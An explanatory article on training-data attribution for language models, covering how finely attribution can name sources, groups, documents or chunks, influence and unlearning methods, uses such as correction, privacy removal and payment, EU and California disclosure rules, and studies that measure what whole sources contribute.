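# Granularity of training-data attribution: naming datasets or individual documents

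## What training-data attribution is and what it can name

Training-data attribution is any method that links what a language model writes or can do to parts of the data it was trained on. One demonstration, in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), credited a generated sentence about loss aversion 24% to Wikipedia and 23% to the scientific paper archive arXiv, and readers asked which pages those were.

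Useful attribution requires deciding how small a piece of the training data to name and what it means for a generated sentence to come from that piece.

### What a corpus contains

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, a long first stage in which it is trained to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus. Many developers keep their corpus secret, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its own, so outsiders can examine Dolma 3, the corpus behind its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists six families of sources in the training mix, which totals 5.93 trillion tokens.

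| Source | Kind of text | Share of tokens | Documents, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 76.1% | 3.15 billion |
| olmOCR science PDFs | Academic documents | 13.6% | 83.8 million |
| Stack-Edu | Code from GitHub | 6.89% | 526 million |
| FineMath 3+ | Web pages on mathematics | 2.56% | 95.5 million |
| arXiv | Papers with their LaTeX notation | 0.86% | 9.10 million |
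| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedic text | 0.04% | 4.24 million |

The last column adds up to about 3.87 billion documents, but about two thirds of them are repeats. Ai2 first deduplicated its web text, cutting it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and then added repeats back, with up to seven copies of the pages it rated best. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) counted the mix again by document identifier and found 1,263,587,168 unique documents. (A footnote in the Olmo 3 paper describes its document counts as unique, but its table lists 3.95 million arXiv documents in the raw collection and 9.10 million in the mix, which only repeats can explain.) Removing a document from Dolma 3 therefore has to mean removing every copy.

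A search of Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* can turn up a page that Olmo 3 was not trained on. According to its dataset card, the pool's 9 trillion tokens are the material before mixing, and the data used to train Olmo 3 is in a different dataset.

An attribution can name a piece of such a corpus at four levels.

The coarsest unit is the source, such as "Wikipedia" or "arXiv". A source label records how text reached the corpus, which is not quite the same as where it originated. FineMath, for example, is a selection of Common Crawl pages. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter stage whose data included 3.0 billion tokens of questions and answers that another language model had written from Wikipedia passages. That is more text than the 2.51 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the pretraining mix, and it has a different label.

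The level below the source is the group, which is any set of documents that an analyst scores together. Matlin and colleagues sorted the web pages and PDFs of Dolma 3 with WebOrganizer, a classification scheme with 24 topics (such as Health, Politics and Social Life) and 24 formats (such as News Article, Tutorial and Q&A Forum). Pairing each topic with each format gives 576 groups, and a single group can contain both web pages and PDFs, which come from different sources. The group for academic writing on science and technology has 44 million documents, while the one for technical documentation on social life has 436.

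The next level is the individual document, such as a web page, a paper or a file of code. Most people mean this level when they ask where an answer came from, but naming a document may not identify the original source. When Ai2 found a cluster of near-identical web pages, it kept the copy with the latest crawl date, so the page in the corpus may be a reprint and the original may be missing from the corpus.

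The finest of the four is the chunk, a passage of a few sentences that a search system stores and looks up as one unit. Naming the chunk helps more when the document is long. Dividing tokens by documents in the table's underlying figures gives an average of about 590 tokens for the Wikipedia and Wikibooks entries and about 9,600 for the academic PDFs, so a reader who is given only the name of a PDF still has a lot of text to search. Chunks have no natural boundaries, so whoever builds the search system decides where to divide the text.

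### Three meanings of "comes from"

Suppose a model answers that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across, and a page in its training data gives that figure. Someone who says the answer comes from the page could mean that the page caused it. In that case, without the page in its training data, the model would have answered differently or with less confidence. They could also mean that the page is about the same thing as the answer, or only that it contains the same words.

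The Moon question comes from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which treats the test a text must pass and the collection of candidate texts as separate components of an attribution. Several of the paper's tests compare only content. An exact match requires the same words, a paraphrase requires the same claim in other words, and entailment requires that the claim follow logically from the text. These tests don't involve the model, so the same pages would pass if a different model gave the same answer, and a page never used to train any model might pass too. A causal test, by contrast, concerns one particular model and can identify only text from that model's training data.

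Resemblance, as search software usually measures it, is a looser relation than paraphrase or entailment. Similarity retrieval finds text whose numerical representation is close to the output's, so a page that gets the Moon's diameter wrong could easily count as close to a sentence that gets it right.

Attribution also requires a definition of cause. Most methods estimate whether removing a text would change the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Worledge and colleagues propose checking whether the meaning of the answer would change. The page counts as a contributor if, without it, the model would have said "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it would have said "3,475,000 meters", which makes the same claim as the original answer. The probability of the original wording might have changed considerably in either case.

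In practice, these meanings can pick out different passages. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), using a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the 365 million web passages that formed its whole pretraining corpus. They took 5,415 simple facts, such as the country a college is in, and ranked the passages for each fact in different ways. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, put a passage that stated the fact among its top ten for 84.5% of facts. Their own method, which estimates influence on the model, did so for 51.5%. They then trained the finished model for one extra step on each top-ranked passage and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 2.11% for passages from the influence method and 0.83% for those from keyword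 search.

Some of the influential passages look odd to a human reader. The model correctly completed a prompt about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", and the top-ranked passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model was most likely guessing from the first name. A keyword search for the fact would rightly rank that biography low, but the biography may explain the model's answer better than a passage that states the fact. The effect sizes are rough, because one extra training step at the end only approximates what a passage did during the original training. The reversal is hard to explain as noise, since it appeared again in a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Chang and colleagues also found that the passages their method picked stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, though the gap was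 still wide in the largest model they tried.

An analyst can choose the meaning of an attribution independently of its level. They can retrain a model without Wikipedia (cause, at the level of a source), count how many phrases of an answer occur verbatim somewhere in arXiv (same words, also at the level of a source), or look for the page closest in meaning to an answer (resemblance, at the level of a document). The loss-aversion percentages express resemblance, because they show how the concepts that the model used for the passage are spread across its training sources. A month later, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) traced outputs of the same model to particular training documents, again by closeness of meaning, which made the answer more specific but no more causal.

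### The leave-one-out effect

For the causal meaning there is an exact definition, and it serves as the standard that cheaper methods try to approximate. The idea is to train the model with a document and without it, and compare. In slightly simplified notation, the version in Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, reads:

τ(d) = E[ f(x, A(D)) ] − E[ f(x, A(D ∖ {d})) ]

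D is the full set of training documents, d is one document in it, and D ∖ {d} is everything except d. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the model trained on D. The function f measures how a model behaves on some input x; it could be the probability that the model gives to the sentence about loss aversion. E is the average over many training runs, which is needed because the starting parameter values and usually the order of the documents are random, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. The result, τ(d) (the Greek letter tau), is the leave-one-out effect of d.

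If models trained on everything give the sentence a probability of 0.30 on average, and models trained without the document give it 0.29, then τ(d) is 0.01. A negative value would mean the document made the sentence less likely.

The definition for a group has the same shape:

τ(G) = E[ g(A(D)) ] − E[ g(A(D ∖ G)) ]

G is a set of documents that the developers leave out together, such as all those on one topic or in one format, or the whole of Wikipedia. The function g can measure any property of the finished model, such as the probability of one sentence, as before, or accuracy on a whole benchmark. Benchmark accuracy suits questions about abilities better than questions about single outputs.

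Nobody can apply the first formula to a modern corpus. Measuring each of n documents takes at least n + 1 trained models, one on the full data and one with each document left out. Ettinger and colleagues put the complete training of their 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices. Repeating that just once for each of 1.26 billion documents, with no averaging over multiple runs, would cost about $3.5 quadrillion and occupy the same machines for more than 190 million years.

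Attributing to groups costs less, because k groups need only k + 1 models. At the same price per model, the 576 topic-and-format groups would cost about $1.6 billion and the six source families about $19 million. A rich laboratory could afford the $19 million, but for most purposes that is too much to spend to learn what a source such as Wikipedia contributes.

### Gradients and unlearning

The two usual ways round retraining both start from a model that already exists.

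One method compares gradients. During training, a model predicts each next token of a text, and the training algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to improve those predictions. The gradient of the text is that adjustment, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each parameter. An output also has a gradient, which is the adjustment that would make the model more likely to produce it. If a training document and an output have similar gradients, then training on the document made the model more likely to produce the output.

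Suppose a toy model has three parameters. Training on a document would shift them by +2, −1 and 0, and training on the output would shift them by +1, −1 and +3. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. A positive total suggests that the document helped produce the output, a negative total that it hindered it, and a total near zero that the two are barely related. Influence functions are formulas that refine this comparison into an estimate of the leave-one-out effect. They require processing each document once more, which takes a lot of computation for a large corpus but far less than retraining the model for every document. Their main weakness is that they usually rely on the model as it is at the end of training. By then, a fact that the model learned early and thoroughly produces hardly any adjustment, so the documents it was learned from can score low. Chang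 and colleagues suspect that this happened with some of their most common facts.

Unlearning starts with the finished model and trains it further to make it lose what it learned from chosen documents while keeping its other abilities as intact as possible. If the model then does worse at some task, the documents probably mattered for that task. Working on one topic at a time, Matlin and colleagues had the model unlearn up to 2,000 documents with high influence scores, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop after unlearning the same number of random documents on the same topic.

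Unlearning takes much less compute than retraining, but it doesn't produce the model that training without the documents would have produced. *OriginBlame* (2026), which describes a tool for recording where each training record came from, also tests unlearning on chosen records that the model had memorised. Their content could still be extracted afterwards, because the model had absorbed the knowledge beyond the boundaries of those records. So if a fact can still be extracted after a page is unlearned, that doesn't show the page was irrelevant.

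## Deciding how specific the answer must be

How specific an attribution must be depends on how it will be used. A website owner can correct a single page, a developer can change how much text from each source goes into the next model, and a publisher can bill for an article but not for a topic. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) advise developers to attribute at the level where they can intervene. Their advice is about choosing pretraining data, but it works for most other uses too.

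### Correcting false statements

Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a treaty, and a tool attributes the date to Wikipedia. That leaves millions of articles to search. Naming a group, such as encyclopedic writing on history, narrows the search but doesn't identify the page. If the tool names the document, a reader can check whether the page is wrong or the model misreported it, and can ask the site to fix an error. If the document is a 300-page PDF, the reader also needs to know which chunk to check.

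A model can state a falsehood that no page in its corpus contains. For example, a model that uses first names to guess where people died, as one probably did with Alemayehu Shumye, would be wrong about an Alemayehu who died in California. So it makes sense to search the corpus for pages that state the falsehood before estimating any document's influence. If the search finds none, correcting pages won't help, and it is more useful to ask which group of documents led the model to guess.

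Correcting the page can also only help later models that train on a new copy of it, because the model that made the mistake has already been trained.

### Finding what taught a model an unwanted behaviour

Behaviours such as insulting people are harder to trace to their sources in the training data than facts are, because the text that teaches them may be scattered through millions of otherwise ordinary pages. Coalson and colleagues encountered this problem in a 2025 experiment, which Matlin and colleagues use as their worked example. Coalson's team trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on 1 billion tokens of web text and used influence functions to rank the documents by how much each contributed to toxic output.

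Removing the top-ranked documents did not work well. Dropping the top 10% cut toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of all the documents cut it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of text prediction and lowered its score on a word-prediction test by 13%. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common words that toxic and harmless text share, or from odd tokens in harmless pages.

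The team then scored individual tokens, which are smaller than any chunk, and subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic output. During pretraining, they penalised the model for learning from dense clusters of the highest-scoring tokens, which affected about 2% of the text. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level, with little loss of fluency. This is a strong argument against assuming that documents are always a fine enough unit. It is weaker support for using the method more widely, because the tests at different model sizes reused the same marked tokens from the same text collection. As Matlin and colleagues note, nobody yet knows whether the approach works on other text, or whether it beats a lightweight classifier for toxic words once the compute needed to calculate influence is included.

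Naming the source doesn't help here, because "it came from Common Crawl" is true of most things a model does. Scoring groups of documents is a reasonable start when the behaviour is widespread, though a group score can miss a behaviour caused by very few documents. An investigator needs to look at individual documents or passages before removing anything.

### Choosing data for the next model

Developers put together a training mix by deciding how much web text, code and academic writing to include and by writing rules for which pages to keep. They can't decide separately on each of a billion pages, so a source or a group of documents is the natural level for attribution.

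Matlin and colleagues go further and argue that attribution research in general should be judged by how much it improves these decisions. They distinguish what helped in the past from what will help next. A document that taught a model basic arithmetic may add little once the model can do arithmetic, while a harder text that had no effect early on may become useful later. Giving the most weight in the next run to the documents that were most influential in the past is therefore a poor rule.

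They also point out that a ranking of documents applies only to the run it came from, whereas an explanation can be reused. If attribution showed that, say, explanations with worked steps help models reason, a developer could use a filter that takes little compute to find that property in a different corpus, without running attribution again.

The kind of change matters as well as the level. Removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing the whole mix are different experiments, so an estimate for one does not determine the results of the others. A developer who knows that a model would be worse without its arXiv papers still doesn't know whether doubling the arXiv share would make it better.

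The paper reports no new experiments, but it proposes a test that could prove it wrong. One team would compute attributions on one collection of text (10 billion tokens in the paper's example), identify a property that seems to matter, and use it to select data from a separate collection of 20 billion tokens. Other teams would select from the second collection with simpler tools, such as quality classifiers. Every team would have the same total amount of computation, including what the attribution team uses to compute its attributions. The paper's position would fail, by its own account, if criteria derived from attribution could not beat the simpler tools under these conditions.

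The outcome is hard to predict, partly because familiar signs of quality are less reliable than they look. In several studies that the paper cites, picking web text by its similarity to a reference collection did no better than picking at random. In others, unfiltered text overtook carefully filtered text once the model had trained on the filtered text too many times. Attribution is most useful where a broad group mixes helpful and harmful documents whose effects cancel out. The group's score is then near zero, and a developer who relied on it would leave the whole group alone.

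This seems right as a standard for developers, but it is too narrow for attribution as a whole. Someone who wants a medical record removed from a corpus does not care how the next model scores on a benchmark. The authors also say that showing that a text is useful never gives anyone permission to train on it.

### Removing private or unlawful text

In 2023 the writer Drew Breunig used California's privacy law to ask OpenAI what personal data it held. OpenAI replied that it had searched its training data for Breunig's "verified personal data". But Breunig (2023) pointed out in *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI* that OpenAI had never verified any, and that it was unclear whether it had searched for "Drew Breunig", for the legal first name, Peter, or for nothing. Breunig had a GitHub account with code on it, was named in Wikipedia, and knew that Common Crawl contained personal web pages listing an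 email address.

Those three source names are accurate but too broad to help with removal, since OpenAI could hardly delete all of Common Crawl to remove one email address. Removal requires identifying the document, or just the passage if the rest of the page is harmless, along with every copy. It doesn't require estimating influence, because a private page should be removed whether or not it affected the model. Removal is therefore one of the technically easier uses of attribution, at least for someone who holds the corpus and knows what to search for.

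A website is a sensible unit when the whole site is the problem. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it filters its data for domains known for persistent copyright infringement, using the US Trade Representative's list of piracy markets as a signal. However, blocking a domain doesn't exclude copies on other sites, and deleting text from a corpus doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

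### Paying and crediting authors

Attribution used for payment has to name something that somebody owns. Guide Labs' demonstration gave shares of the credit to Wikipedia and arXiv, but neither name identifies anyone to pay, because volunteers wrote the Wikipedia articles and researchers wrote the papers that arXiv hosts. The paper is also the useful unit for academic credit, since researchers build their careers on their own papers.

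A source can be the right unit when one party owns everything in it, as with a newspaper's archive. The developer can then pay for access to the whole collection and skip attribution. OpenAI describes its partnerships in roughly this way, saying they may give it access to non-public material such as archives and metadata, and may let it show a partner's content to users.

Paying for each use is much harder, because someone has to divide every answer among thousands of possible contributors, and who gets the money depends on what "comes from" means. For the question about Alemayehu Shumye, a scheme that pays for matching content would pay a page that says where he died, while one that pays for influence might instead pay the biography of the professor in California. Most authors would probably find the first result fairer. A company that advertises payment by attribution should therefore state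 whether it measures matching content or influence.

Naming a document isn't enough for automatic payment either, because the payment for a reprinted page would go to the reprinter. A payment scheme needs a register that links copies to their owners, which is more a record-keeping task than a machine-learning one.

### Broad names or documents

Broad names have advantages. People can understand a chart of six sources or even 576 groups, but not a list of a billion pages. Broad units also take less computation to score, and a large group is more likely than a single page to have an effect that stands out from the random differences between training runs. Broad names are most useful for choosing a training mix, because the developer can act directly on the result.

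Dataset-level answers also expose less. A tool that returns "Common Crawl" reveals nothing about Breunig, but one that returns the matching page shows the email address to the user. This partly explains why developers might agree to publish source names but not documents. Publishing the documents also lets rivals benefit from expensive curation, attracts lawsuits and can break confidentiality agreements with suppliers.

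The best example of why attribution should name individual documents comes from images, where researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used dataset behind one of the first popular image generators. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, stress that the public knows about it only because outsiders could look inside the dataset. The dataset's name was already available but gave no sign of the material. Correcting data, deleting it, paying for it and checking whether an attribution was right all require the individual item.

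A compromise between the two sides is possible because a system can compute attribution at one level and report it at another. A developer could score documents privately, publish only the sources, and release a document to someone with a claim on it. In 2024, this kind of compromise already seemed to be the most that outsiders could hope for, because influence methods were becoming affordable for large companies, but the companies had little reason to share their data and governments seemed very unlikely to make them open it to the public. The two disclosure laws now in force require summaries of training data.

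### What the law asks developers to name

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's form, and the required detail depends on where the data came from.

| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose |
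|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether such licences exist, and the type of content (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages that the provider crawled | The crawlers, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
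| User data | The services that it came from |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. No provider has to list individual works. The European Commission reasons that the Act calls only for a summary, and that more detail would reveal commercially sensitive information about how providers select their data. For the same reason, providers don't have to give the proportions of their data mix. A rights holder whose website is missing from the list can ask whether the provider scraped it, but the provider doesn't have to answer.

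A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public-dataset content of its type. A provider whose corpus had the proportions of Dolma 3 would have to name Common Crawl but could leave out arXiv and Wikipedia, which are well below the threshold. The list of domains has a bigger gap because it covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf. A provider that takes its web text from Common Crawl can therefore name that one dataset and list no websites.

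Even the rule for listing domains is unclear. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports doubts about whether the 10% applies to each type of content separately or to all content together, and about how to measure size.

The Commission had no power to enforce any of this for the first year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they gave four of the five a passing grade, with top marks for the Swiss open model Apertus, and failed Microsoft's summary for its Phi model. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. They argued that rights holders need better information to tell whether AI companies respect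 their wishes, and that if small open-source teams can fill in the form, rich laboratories can too.

The EU began enforcing the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A provider of general-purpose models that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

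More summaries appeared, but they were not very specific. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed 39 of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* and found that no provider had named the particular websites it crawled. OpenAI filled in the form for GPT-6 Astra a month later. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it doesn't say which dated snapshots it used. Where the template asks for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. This seems inconsistent with the template, which gives "example.com" as a model entry. OpenAI may be able to defend it by citing the Commission's notice, which elsewhere describes the list as a summary in "narrative form". Until the Commission settles the point, a publisher can't tell from the form whether OpenAI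 crawled its site.

California's law allows even broader answers. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. It lists twelve topics for the summary to cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether any of it is copyrighted or personal. All twelve concern datasets, and none requires the developer to name individual websites or works.

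In June 2024, California's AB 2013 asked for "sample values", which would have shown the public some actual records, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected at the time that disclosure could expose business strategies. The California Labor Federation supported the bill so that people could find out whether their personal information might have been used. The final law asks only for a description of the types of data. It barely helps people find this out, since a developer can answer that its datasets include personal information without saying whose.

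The law's first deadline was 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) read the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic and noted that neither company identified specific datasets. Whitmer and Rashkovich compare the law to an ingredient label, and the comparison also fits the law's limits, since a label lists flour but not the farm that grew the wheat. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether the chatbot Grok trained on a particular drawing. It concludes that a summary may give the illustrator a dataset and a range of dates to look into, but no searchable list of works.

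xAI, which develops Grok, sued California in December 2025 to block even this level of disclosure. It argued that the law compels speech and forces it to give up trade secrets, and that a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replied that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

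The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones and is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, backed the state on appeal. It argues that disclosure helps reporters do their work and that training on newsrooms' material infringes on their data (Mother Jones, *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit*). The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November and seemed sceptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins (2026), *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in effect.

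A full list of domains would be much more useful to rights holders than either set of disclosures, because a publisher could look up its own site. Authors whose work appears on other people's sites would need a way to search for the work itself, which neither law provides.

| Use | Level to ask for | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false statement | Document, plus the chunk if it is long | Someone has to read and fix the page |
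| Finding the cause of an unwanted behaviour | Group first, then documents or smaller pieces | The cause may be widespread or very local |
| Choosing the next training mix | Source or group | Developers set proportions and write general rules |
| Removing private or unlawful text | Every copy of the document or passage | Deleting a whole source removes too much |
| Paying or crediting authors | Individual work, or a collection with one owner | The money or credit needs a recipient |
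| Public disclosure | Dataset and website domain, with a search for single works | Rights holders need to find their own material |

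## Measuring what a whole source contributes

A developer can measure what a source such as arXiv contributes in four ways: retrain the model without it, make a finished model unlearn it, train many small models on different mixes, or build the model so that someone can switch off the part trained on that source. All four measure the source's effect on the model rather than how closely the model's output resembles the source. They require very different amounts of compute, and they don't all measure the same change.

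### Retraining without the source

Retraining a model without a whole source directly measures that source's leave-one-out effect. Doing this for six source families at the scale of Olmo 3 would cost about $19 million, so published studies use much smaller models.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They sorted the 22 sources of the Pile, an open corpus, into nine families, then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole Pile and nine more on the Pile with a different family removed each time. They gave all ten models some further training on question answering and scored them on 27 question-answering tests. The last column of this table divides the change in score by the share of the Pile removed.

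| Family removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score | Change per 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −0.18 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 14.9% | −1.2 | −0.08 |
| Other academic papers | 12.9% | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| Legal | 9.0% | −0.6 | −0.07 |
| OpenWeb (a smaller web collection) | 6.9% | −1.4 | −0.20 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −0.39 |
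| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | −0.14 |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.33 |

Common Crawl has the largest total effect, but it is also the largest family. Books had more than twice the effect per unit of text. Someone asking whether a model could do without Common Crawl altogether needs the total, while someone deciding whether to license more books needs the effect per unit of text. The figure for Books is an average over the books already in the corpus, so the next million books might add less.

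The small effects in the table are unreliable. Longpre and colleagues could train each model only once, so a difference of a few tenths may be due to chance, and dividing it by a tiny share magnifies it. This probably happened with the figure for Social.

Size causes a second problem. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion tokens and one source supplies 4 billion of them. A model trained on the other 6 billion has missed one kind of text, but it has also had 40% less training. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, separated the two effects using a small model and eight datasets of different sizes. Large datasets looked especially influential when each comparison model was trained only once on the remaining datasets, but size no longer gave them this advantage when every model had the same number of training steps, with more text from the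 other datasets filling the gap. The second design is better for a developer with a fixed computing budget, who is choosing between one kind of text and another.

The results also depend on the test. Books helped question answering most relative to its size, but removing it also reduced toxic output more than removing any other family did. Removing Wikipedia made the model more toxic.

### Overlap between sources

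Removing the academic papers slightly raised the model's score on academic questions, by 2.2, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover many academic topics, so most of the relevant information remained without the papers. Similarly, on questions based on Wikipedia, removing Wikipedia lowered the score by 1.3, while removing Books lowered it by 3.5.

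If removing a source has almost no effect, the model may have learned nothing from it, or may have learned the same things from other sources. Deduplication doesn't settle which, because two sources can contain the same fact in different words.

Sources can also depend on each other. Imagine a test on which 10 questions draw on two sources, A and B.

| What the sources contain | Answers lost without A | Answers lost without B | Answers lost without both |
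|---|---|---|---|
| Each has everything the 10 questions need | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Each has half of what every question needs | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The separate effects add up to 0 in the top row and 20 in the bottom row, although the two sources together account for 10 answers in each row. Removal effects are therefore not shares of credit and need not add up to 100%.

The results for the Pile look more like the top row. The nine families make up the whole corpus, and their separate effects add up to −10.5. But removing all nine would leave a model with no pretraining, which would surely lose far more than that.

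The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, is one way to make the sources' contributions add up to the total. It averages what each source adds when the sources are added one at a time, over every possible order. In both rows of the example, A and B get 5 answers each. These equal shares are convenient for dividing a payment, but a developer most needs to know the effect of dropping a source, and the shares hide that dropping A loses no answers in one row and 10 in the other.

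### Unlearning the source

Unlearning avoids training a new model for each source. In their version, UnTrac, Isonuma and Titov take a sample of 10,000 passages from a source and run training in reverse, adjusting the model's parameters to make those passages less likely. They then measure how much the model's predictions on a test have changed. Repeating this for every source ranks the sources. With a model of 125 million parameters, each source took about four hours on one graphics processor.

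A faster variant reverses the procedure by making the model unlearn the test and then checking which sources the model has become worse at predicting. This takes one unlearning run of about 30 minutes, however many sources there are, plus the time to check the sources.

Isonuma and Titov also trained models that each left out one of the eight datasets, to compare their estimates with the real effects. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. With datasets of equal size, UnTrac's estimates had a correlation of 0.42 for toxic text, 0.74 for biased text and 0.31 for false answers. With unequal sizes, the figures were 0.40, 0.52 and 0.25. Older gradient methods usually did worse, and for toxic text with equal sizes none got above 0.21.

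A correlation of 0.4 is too weak to rank eight sources with any confidence, though Isonuma and Titov regard it as good agreement and it's better than the alternatives they tried. The correlation also depends on the training algorithm. For toxic text, it was 0.42 with Adam, a standard algorithm, and −0.15 with a simpler one. They chose their settings by checking the toxic-text results against known right answers, which someone who has only the finished model wouldn't have.

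In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) tried unlearning on a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They tested 48 datasets, including whole sources such as Wikipedia and narrower sets such as arXiv papers on statistics. They chose 2,000 samples at random from each, whereas Matlin and colleagues had Olmo 3 unlearn documents with high influence scores. Whenever the model got worse at predicting other text, they paused the unlearning and retrained it on other text until it recovered. They stopped when the model predicted the target text as badly as it had originally predicted a scrambled version of that text. They then ran the resulting model on 31 benchmarks.

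To check that the procedure was precise, they made the model unlearn Wikipedia's mathematics articles and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics, from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics, and only from 4.7 to 5.1 on law. This pattern makes sense because physics uses more mathematics than law does. But it also means that worse performance on physics after unlearning doesn't show that the mathematics articles taught the model physics, since the procedure may have damaged something that both subjects use.

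Unlearning Books caused larger than average losses in 16 kinds of ability, the most of any dataset. This agrees with the removal results from the Pile, which is encouraging because the method, model and corpus were all different.

Other results are hard to believe as measures of contribution. After the model unlearned 2,000 examples of backtracking, a technique for solving puzzles by trial and error, its score on a coding test fell from 12.8% to zero. It's very unlikely that leaving those examples out of pretraining would have produced a model that couldn't code. Zhao and colleagues built the algorithm datasets from a separate collection of solutions to programming problems. To some of these they added text that they generated with GPT-4 for the study, so Llama 2 can't have been trained on that text. The other datasets came from RedPajama, an open imitation of the first Llama's training corpus,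 because Meta didn't publish the corpus for Llama 2.

Unlearning is therefore best for narrowing down a long list of sources. Before acting on the result, a developer should retrain at least a small model without the source in question.

### Training small models on many mixes

Removing a source shows what happens when its share goes to zero, but developers more often want to know whether the share should be 5% or 10%. Mixture regression is designed for this. It has three steps:

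1. Train many small models, each on a different mix of sources.
2. Fit a formula that predicts a model's test score from its mix.
3. Use the formula to find the mix with the best predicted score.

An influential early version, RegMix, divided the Pile into 17 sources and trained 512 models, each with 1 million parameters, on 1 billion tokens per model, according to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026). Those models were probably too small. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which describes the method Ai2 developed for Olmo 3, compared small models with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixes. Models with at least 15 million parameters ranked the mixes in nearly the same order as the large ones (a correlation above 0.89), but the correlation was only 0.73 for 1-million-parameter models.

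Chen and colleagues also found that the number of small models has to grow in proportion to the number of sources. Their rule is 3(m + 1) models for m sources, which gives 21 models for six source families and 1,731 for all 576 topic-and-format groups.

The version closest to attribution is by Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*. Their formula is a weighted sum:

predicted score = β₁π₁ + β₂π₂ + … + β_dπ_d

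Here π₁ is the share of the mix that comes from the first source or group, β₁ is the value of that group, and d is the number of groups. The values are shifted to average zero, so a positive β means a group is better than average. If science pages have a β of 0.2, moving 5% of the mix from an average group to science raises the predicted score by 0.01. Because β measures value per unit of the mix, a group doesn't get a high β just for being large.

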